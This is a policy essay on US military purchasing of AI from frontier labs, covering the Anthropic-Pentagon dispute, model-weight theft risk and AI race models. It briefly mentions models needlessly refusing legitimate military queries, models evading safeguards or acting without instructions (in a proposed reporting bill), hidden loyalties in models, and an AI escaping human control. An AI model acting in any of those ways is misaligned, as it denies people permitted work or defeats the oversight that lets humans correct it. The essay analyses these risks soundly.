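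Smaller labs may care more about government contracts, because a military contract could be a large share of income for a start-up like Reflection, which was on the Pentagon's May list. The government therefore probably has the most influence over smaller labs, whose models it needs least.

A state also has leverage over the big labs because it makes the rules they operate under. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's order on foreign access led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for all its customers, which no ordinary buyer could have achieved by cancelling a purchase. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in the same month required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying models that the military depends on. The memo protects the Pentagon from some of the conduct it said it feared from Anthropic, and it applies to every vendor, whatever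 their contracts say.

### Mythos after the ban

The formula predicts that a lab has the most power when it offers something no rival can match. The government's response to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model with exceptional hacking ability, is a good example.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump ordered agencies never to do business with the company again. It restricted access to selected organisations that would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed ways to work together.

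According to press reports, the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin cited these reports and noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services around the end of February. By mid-April, Lin's injunction had lifted the government-wide ban, so NASA could reverse that decision. The NSA's case is harder to explain, because the agency belongs to the Pentagon, and the D.C. Circuit had refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. Anthropic was providing some of its cybersecurity help to national security agencies for free, which may have fallen outside a ban on purchases. But an official who really feared that Anthropic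 might sabotage its models would presumably be as wary of a free model as of a paid one.

Suppose Mythos could help an agency prevent $200 million in damage from cyberattacks, and the next best model could prevent half as much. Anthropic's lead would be worth $100 million to that agency, which could then justify accepting restrictions or political embarrassment that it would not accept for a chatbot. The lead would shrink as other labs caught up, so Anthropic's bargaining power would probably be temporary.

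Civilian agencies also returned to Anthropic for ordinary work. The health department's planned sole-source award and the later government-wide discount both came after the courts had lifted the ban outside the Pentagon. The health department seems to have chosen Anthropic because switching was difficult, whereas the government wanted Mythos for its ability. Both reasons made the government less willing to do without Anthropic, and both remained after the president's order.

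### What the other labs accepted

The eight companies that signed in May agreed to provide their technology "for lawful operational use", according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, accepted that phrase. It is close to what Anthropic refused, and it appears to let the military use these models for any lawful purpose.

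These labs may still have kept some safeguards. A lab that accepts the Pentagon's terms on military use in its contract can still try to limit that use by training the model to refuse some requests or by monitoring how people use it. OpenAI's February deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater", but he was a competitor who had just lost the business. The government has redacted the oversight section of OpenAI's agreement, so outsiders can't easily judge whether he was right.

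The request for "minimal refusal rates" shows why these other safeguards matter. If a model seldom refuses anything and the contract allows all lawful uses, the lab has given up two of its three ways of limiting what the military does. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the phrase is from a draft, but the evidence is confusing. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that both parties signed a document on 6 February indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract. That contract had the same version number as the one containing the phrase. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

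OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had rejected the phrase and that the department had agreed to remove it. If so, a lab refused one of the Pentagon's requests and kept its contract. But OpenAI was probably in an unusually good bargaining position, because this happened just before the Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic, when the department badly needed a second lab on its classified networks.

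Fewer refusals would not necessarily make a military model dangerous. An army has legitimate reasons to ask about explosives or computer attacks, and a model trained for the public may decline to answer. The health agency had the same kind of problem with the commercial version of Claude. It matters which refusals the lab removes and whether anyone checks the results. A low refusal rate could come from fixing needless refusals, or from making the model obey an order to identify every person at a protest.

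Google has changed its position the most. In 2018 it withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that produced today's Maven system, after thousands of its employees protested. Toh and Mullins write that Palantir took over the work and the programme continued. Google had therefore given up the business without getting much in return. By 2026, it had agreed to put its AI on classified networks for any lawful operational use.

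Some OpenAI and Google employees disagree with their companies' approach. Both companies had signed agreements with the Pentagon, but the D.C. Circuit's opinion lists a group of their staff, acting in a personal capacity, among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

### Who should set the limits

Whether this outcome is good depends partly on who ought to decide how the military uses AI. Michael argued that the military's rules and policies should not be in the hands of one private company. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can replace the chief executive of a lab. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds a practical objection: the military can't plan with confidence if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. (Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, wrote the only outside brief supporting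 the government in the D.C. Circuit.)

Michael said that during the negotiations in December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in military decisions. Still, a commander responding to a missile attack would not want to call the company first.

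The opposing view is that "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. Congress has often been slow to regulate new technology. If AI can use records that the government may lawfully collect to build a detailed picture of millions of Americans, that use could be legal because no one had anticipated it. The Pentagon can play one lab against another to remove a company's safeguard before Congress has written a law to replace it.

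Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance rest on somewhat different grounds. The weapons limit was mainly about reliability, and a manufacturer is well placed to know when its product is likely to fail, which is why an aircraft maker sets a maximum load. The surveillance limit depended more on a judgement about how much power a government should have over its citizens. Anthropic also had some technical reasons for it, since Claude might collect more information than its user intended, but a company has less claim to settle the question of government power.

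The two sides agree on more than the litigation suggests. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it leave Anthropic. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Lin and the government agree that the Pentagon may choose another lab. So both sides can accept that a lab may refuse to sell for a purpose it considers unsafe and that the Pentagon may then buy elsewhere. They disagree about whether the government may also punish the lab for refusing.

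But under that arrangement, a lab's refusal does little to stop a use that a capable rival will allow. Anyone who wants a firm limit on military AI will have to get it into law or persuade officials to put it in every contract. At the Pentagon, Hegseth needed only a memo to require the "any lawful use" term, and a later secretary could issue another to require human approval before a weapon fires.

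In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a more modest use of the government's buying power. Their bill would make large AI contractors tell the Pentagon how they protect their models, who has access to the model weights, and whether the models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. Vincent reports that companies would have to confirm every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour in a model.

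The bill would set reporting rules without restricting how the military uses AI. The rules would apply equally to all companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, so no lab could win business by offering to disclose less. A lab could still avoid them by giving up its Pentagon work, which is a real possibility because that work is small. Each of the four labs with a 2025 award would qualify if the threshold refers to contract ceilings, but if it refers to money committed, the $2 million each received at signing would fall far short.

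## Does buying from several labs spread dangerous capabilities?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a single national project partly because it would be easier to protect from spies and would have room to slow down when its work became dangerous. If he is right, a government that spreads its contracts across several labs may help spread dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or designing biological weapons.

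The worry that buying from several labs spreads dangerous capabilities combines three claims: that more labs give thieves more places to steal from, that labs race harder and take less care when there are more of them, and that government contracts create capable labs that would not otherwise exist. The third claim matters most to a buyer, because if the same labs would exist whoever won the government's business, buying from fewer of them would do little to prevent theft or racing.

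### More places to steal from

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the lab's safeguards. Suppose each of n labs has the same yearly chance, p, of losing its weights, and the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one lab loses them is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5% a year, the annual chance is 5% for one lab and 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴) for four. Over five years, the chance is 23% for one lab and 64% for four.

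But a purchasing decision rarely changes how many labs there are. If the Pentagon had signed with only one lab in 2025, the other three would still have had weights worth stealing, and the yearly chance of a theft would still have been 18.5%. To reduce it to 5%, the government would have had to close the other three labs or merge all four.

Purchases create some new targets for theft. When the military runs a model on classified networks, it keeps a copy of the weights outside the lab's own systems, and four suppliers can mean four such copies. Classified networks are probably harder to break into than a lab's, so these copies should add less risk than the originals.

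Merging the labs might not help as much as the formula suggests, because every foreign spy agency that wanted American AI would concentrate on one target. If that raised the merged lab's yearly chance of theft above 18.5%, the country would be worse off than with four labs. The thief might also get more advanced AI, since a lab with all four labs' chips could be a year ahead of where any of them would have been alone.

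The labs are also unlikely to be equally secure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found a widening gap in companies' overall risk management, as a few adopted stronger controls while others neglected basic safeguards. Suppose three labs each have a 2% chance of theft and the fourth has a 14% chance, which keeps the average at 5%. The chance of at least one theft is about 19%. Removing the weakest lab would reduce it to about 6%, while removing one of the stronger labs would reduce it only to about 17%. A government worried about theft should therefore care more about which labs it helps to grow than about how many it buys from.

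Contracts can also make theft less likely if they require better security. Suppose a requirement halves a lab's chance of having its weights stolen, from 5% to 2.5%. If the government puts it in contracts with all four labs, the chance of at least one theft falls from 18.5% to 9.6%. If the government buys from only one lab, the chance falls only to 16.4%, because the other three aren't bound by the requirement.

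### How well the labs protect their weights

The usual measure is a five-level scale from a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and Levels 4 and 5 to stop hackers who work for governments.

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 (cited in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that this was well below the level needed to stop a state like China.

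*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reported Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic had described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer met that standard.

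Outsiders have broken into the labs' systems before. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which also puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3, says that a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and describes a recent cluster of incidents at Anthropic as more concerning. Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the start-up Hacktron took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that hackers used Claude to break into OpenAI as part of a programme for finding security flaws. Taking over an account is much easier than copying a model's weights, but it can be the first step towards copying them.

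So 5% a year may be too low if a capable state makes a serious attempt. At 20% per lab, the chance of at least one theft would be 20% with one lab and 59% with four, if the labs' risks are independent. The difference is smaller if the labs have similar weaknesses. In the extreme case, an attacker who can steal from one lab can steal from them all, and a theft is no more likely with four labs than with one.

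A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a company collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. In September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) accused six companies based in China of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). These models come from the four labs that won Pentagon awards in 2025. Buying from only one of them would not have protected the other three, or even the chosen lab if it kept selling to the public. A closed national project that sold nothing would be harder to distil, but the public could not use its models.

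Rosen told the Financial Times that, to protect themselves better, the labs would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and limit what employees can see, all of which could slow their work. A lab that did this alone might fall behind its rivals, which is a good reason to impose the same rules on every lab. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) likewise argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility, rather than as a business decision for the labs.

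A contract is a rather weak way to impose such rules. Federal contracts are small next to the leading labs' revenue, so a lab could give up its contract to avoid them. A law would also cover labs that don't sell to the government. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a hazard scale like those for nuclear sites, with stronger safeguards for more dangerous models and independent examiners inside the companies. It compares these examiners to the Pentagon inspectors who already work in weapons factories. Until there is such a law, officials could at least refuse to buy from labs below a set security level.

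### Do more labs race harder?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). It also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

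A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams choose the same safety level, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But if it would have won anyway, which happens 1/n of the time, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

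s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

With more teams, each is less likely to win and therefore less likely to cause the disaster through its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. When the safety level is below its maximum of 1, doubling the number of teams halves it.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With e set at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

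| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, four teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, four teams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 68% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% | 12% | 22% |

When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is 4, capability matters four times as much, so a team gains less by dropping precautions and the risk is lower.

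Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it reduces the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams have a reason to take risks. With four teams instead of two, the winner is less likely to be weak, so the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% to 3.1%.

Real labs in 2026 seem closer to the bottom row, because each can test a rival's model on the day it comes out. But labs also keep unreleased models that outsiders can't test. In the bottom row, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.05, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.1. That is worrying because the top two labs were roughly tied in November.

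A project without rivals could still cause a disaster through ignorance or bad management, but the model implies that it would be perfectly safe, because a lone team would have no reason to cut safety. The model also includes no regulators, and no customers who would pay more for a safer product. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it also assumes that a disaster harms all the firms equally.

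A later model, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), gives less reason to hope that a modest cut in the number of labs would help. In it, the winner gains so much that players race no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be. If that is right, going from four labs to two would leave both still racing.

Splitting a contract might even ease a race. Finishing first is worth more if one lab will win all the government's business than if four labs share it and the runners-up still get something. In the model, raising the value of finishing first has the same effect as greater enmity. But labs stand to earn so much more from commercial customers that federal purchasing probably has little effect either way.

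### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that it is very unclear whether merging Western labs would be good or bad. Their best guess was that it would be bad because it would concentrate power, but they weighed that against possible benefits for race dynamics and security.

A merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside a merged project could still race one another and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because labs look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

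Merging the American labs could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling American chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause before building superintelligence. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger by the need to beat China, they might find it hard to stop even with a long lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports part of this argument, concluding that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

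Hadshar and Davidson thought a single project's weights would be harder to steal, because the project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help. But they thought it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and that a very large project might be easier to get into than several smaller ones because it would have more staff and buildings. They thought stronger defences would keep out most groups, but that China has the skill to keep trying and would have a stronger motive after a merger. So a merger seems more likely to keep weights from terrorists and weaker states than from China.

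Hadshar and Davidson were most worried about concentration of power. A merged project would have no Western rival with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and hidden loyalties in its models would be harder to find. It would also have less reason to sell its best models widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the government, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Rules could limit all this, for example by requiring the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models. But the project could get those rules changed later, and as a monopoly it wouldn't have to sell to survive, as competing labs do.

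They also answered the objection that a merger is bound to happen eventually. Even if training costs keep rising, the market can pay for two labs as long as AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop. If one lab pulled far ahead, the government could make it sell access cheaply or share the weights of older models with its rivals. (Sharing weights would put powerful models in more hands, which would make theft more likely.) And the government can be heavily involved in AI through contracts, without owning or merging labs.

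One serious reply to Hadshar and Davidson is that each separate project adds another chance of building an AI that escapes human control, even if nobody is racing, just as it adds another chance of theft. Another is that if a merged project would be slow and bureaucratic, people who think AI is advancing too fast may see that as an advantage.

Events have also weakened two of Hadshar and Davidson's assumptions. They thought the US government would be willing and able to provide or require strong security at several labs, and that regulating the race looked feasible. Two years later, the two leading labs had not got past level 3, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* still objected that companies decided for themselves which models were dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson had named both assumptions as ways they might be wrong. But a government that has not secured four labs might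 not do better with one, and concentrated power is as dangerous as before.

A later proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, favours a monopoly, provided it is international and stops the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Who controls the projects may therefore matter more than how many there are. Hadshar and Davidson had similarly said that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

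A government that buys from only one lab gets almost none of the benefits of merging the labs, because the other labs can still race and have their model weights stolen.

### Who gained when Anthropic lost its contracts

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a partial test of whether government business creates new labs. In *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, Stone (2026) reported in April that start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and from investors who had shown no interest before. Smack Technologies, a 19-person company that makes software for planning military operations, said officials were asking for demonstrations and wanted to move faster. EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, then signed it within weeks of the dispute becoming public. Its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, said he couldn't prove the two were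 connected but had "a sneaky suspicion" that they were.

These firms got more attention, and in some cases contracts, but that doesn't make them frontier labs. A small company can build a strong model, as Motif did in South Korea, but there is no sign yet that Smack or EdgeRunner has built anything comparable.

Reflection is a better candidate for a case where government buying spread capabilities. It had not released a model when the Pentagon put it on the list for classified networks in May 2026. Michael said that including open-source companies was "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense. Reflection introduced its first model, Beam, in October and published the weights eleven days later. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reported that Beam has about 500 billion parameters and took two months to train on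 several thousand advanced chips.

But private money seems to have mattered much more than the Pentagon's. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, had already put its value at $25 billion in April, before the Pentagon agreement, according to Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. The company then signed deals for $7.3 billion of computing power, $6.3 billion of it from SpaceX in June and $1 billion through the cloud company Nebius in July. The Pentagon has not said what it pays Reflection. Even a contract with the same $200 million ceiling as the 2025 awards would cover less than 3% of that computing bill. The agreement may have reassured investors or suppliers, but the company was clearly able to raise money without it. (SpaceX, which supplies most of the computing power, is also a rival lab.)

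Reflection also publishes its model weights, which are what a thief would want to steal. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that such models are also easier to manipulate. If Reflection kept publishing its weights, a government that helped it reach the frontier would be helping everyone get a frontier model.

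So far, though, Beam has probably spread few capabilities that weren't already available. In Reflection's own tests, it scored about the same as GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in July, which already had a successor by August. The danger would be greater if Reflection published a model better than any other that people could download. The Pentagon could guard against this by contractually requiring a safety review before publication.

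As a rough estimate, suppose a government contract raises a start-up's chance of becoming a fifth frontier lab by 5 percentage points, and each lab has a 5% chance of theft each year. A fifth lab would raise the yearly chance of at least one theft from 18.5% to 22.6%, or about 4 points. The contract makes that lab only 5 points more likely, so it adds about 0.2 points of risk. Security requirements that halved the risk at each of the four existing labs would cut the overall chance by about 9 points. On these assumptions, better security reduces the risk far more than buying from fewer companies.

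### The same kind of discovery in two labs

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

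By then Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in court for months, while OpenAI had expanded its work for the military. Both still developed models capable of such discoveries. If the government had bought from only one of them, the other's researchers would presumably still have found the weaknesses they did.

Anthropic had already published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* in July 2026. The paper describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both. In December, by contrast, the two companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

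Both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. Anthropic did so despite the supply chain designation, so the government got the warning without being on good terms with the lab as a customer. Relying on that would be risky, because the next lab to find such a weakness may be less cooperative or based in another country. As the statement says, American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

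Having two labs with the same kind of secret makes theft more likely. A mathematical method may fit in a few pages, so it could be much easier to steal than a large model's weights. If each company had a 5% chance of losing its secret in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose it is almost 10%. A merged project would have had only one place to guard, but it could not have stopped a foreign lab from making the same discovery. Two independent discoveries are a strong sign that others are possible, which gives banks and governments good reason to replace the vulnerable systems quickly instead of relying on secrecy.

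### What would show that contracts create labs

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing companies that narrowly won a large government contract with similar companies that narrowly lost. If the winners then raised much more money, bought more chips and reached the frontier more often, the contract would probably be the reason. A few famous successes would not show that contracts have this effect, because governments tend to choose companies that were already promising.

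Reflection's case would be stronger evidence if investors had refused to fund it before May and agreed afterwards, or if its lenders had required the Pentagon agreement before lending. An analyst could also look at how much of a lab's computing budget comes from the state. If the government paid for half the chips a company used to reach the frontier, it would be hard to argue that the company would have got there anyway.

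Nine months after Trump's ban, Anthropic still had one of the two leading models, which is good evidence that a large lab can stay at the frontier without federal business. Smaller labs might depend on it more, so researchers should follow what happens to them when a contract ends.

South Korea's frontier programme, due to begin in March 2027, will provide another test. If the companies it supports catch up with the leading labs and comparable Korean companies without support do not, that would show a state can add to the number of frontier labs. But it would not show that ordinary purchases have the same effect, because Korea is paying for chips and data on a scale that matters to its companies. Evidence for that would have to come from a lab whose growth depended on government orders.
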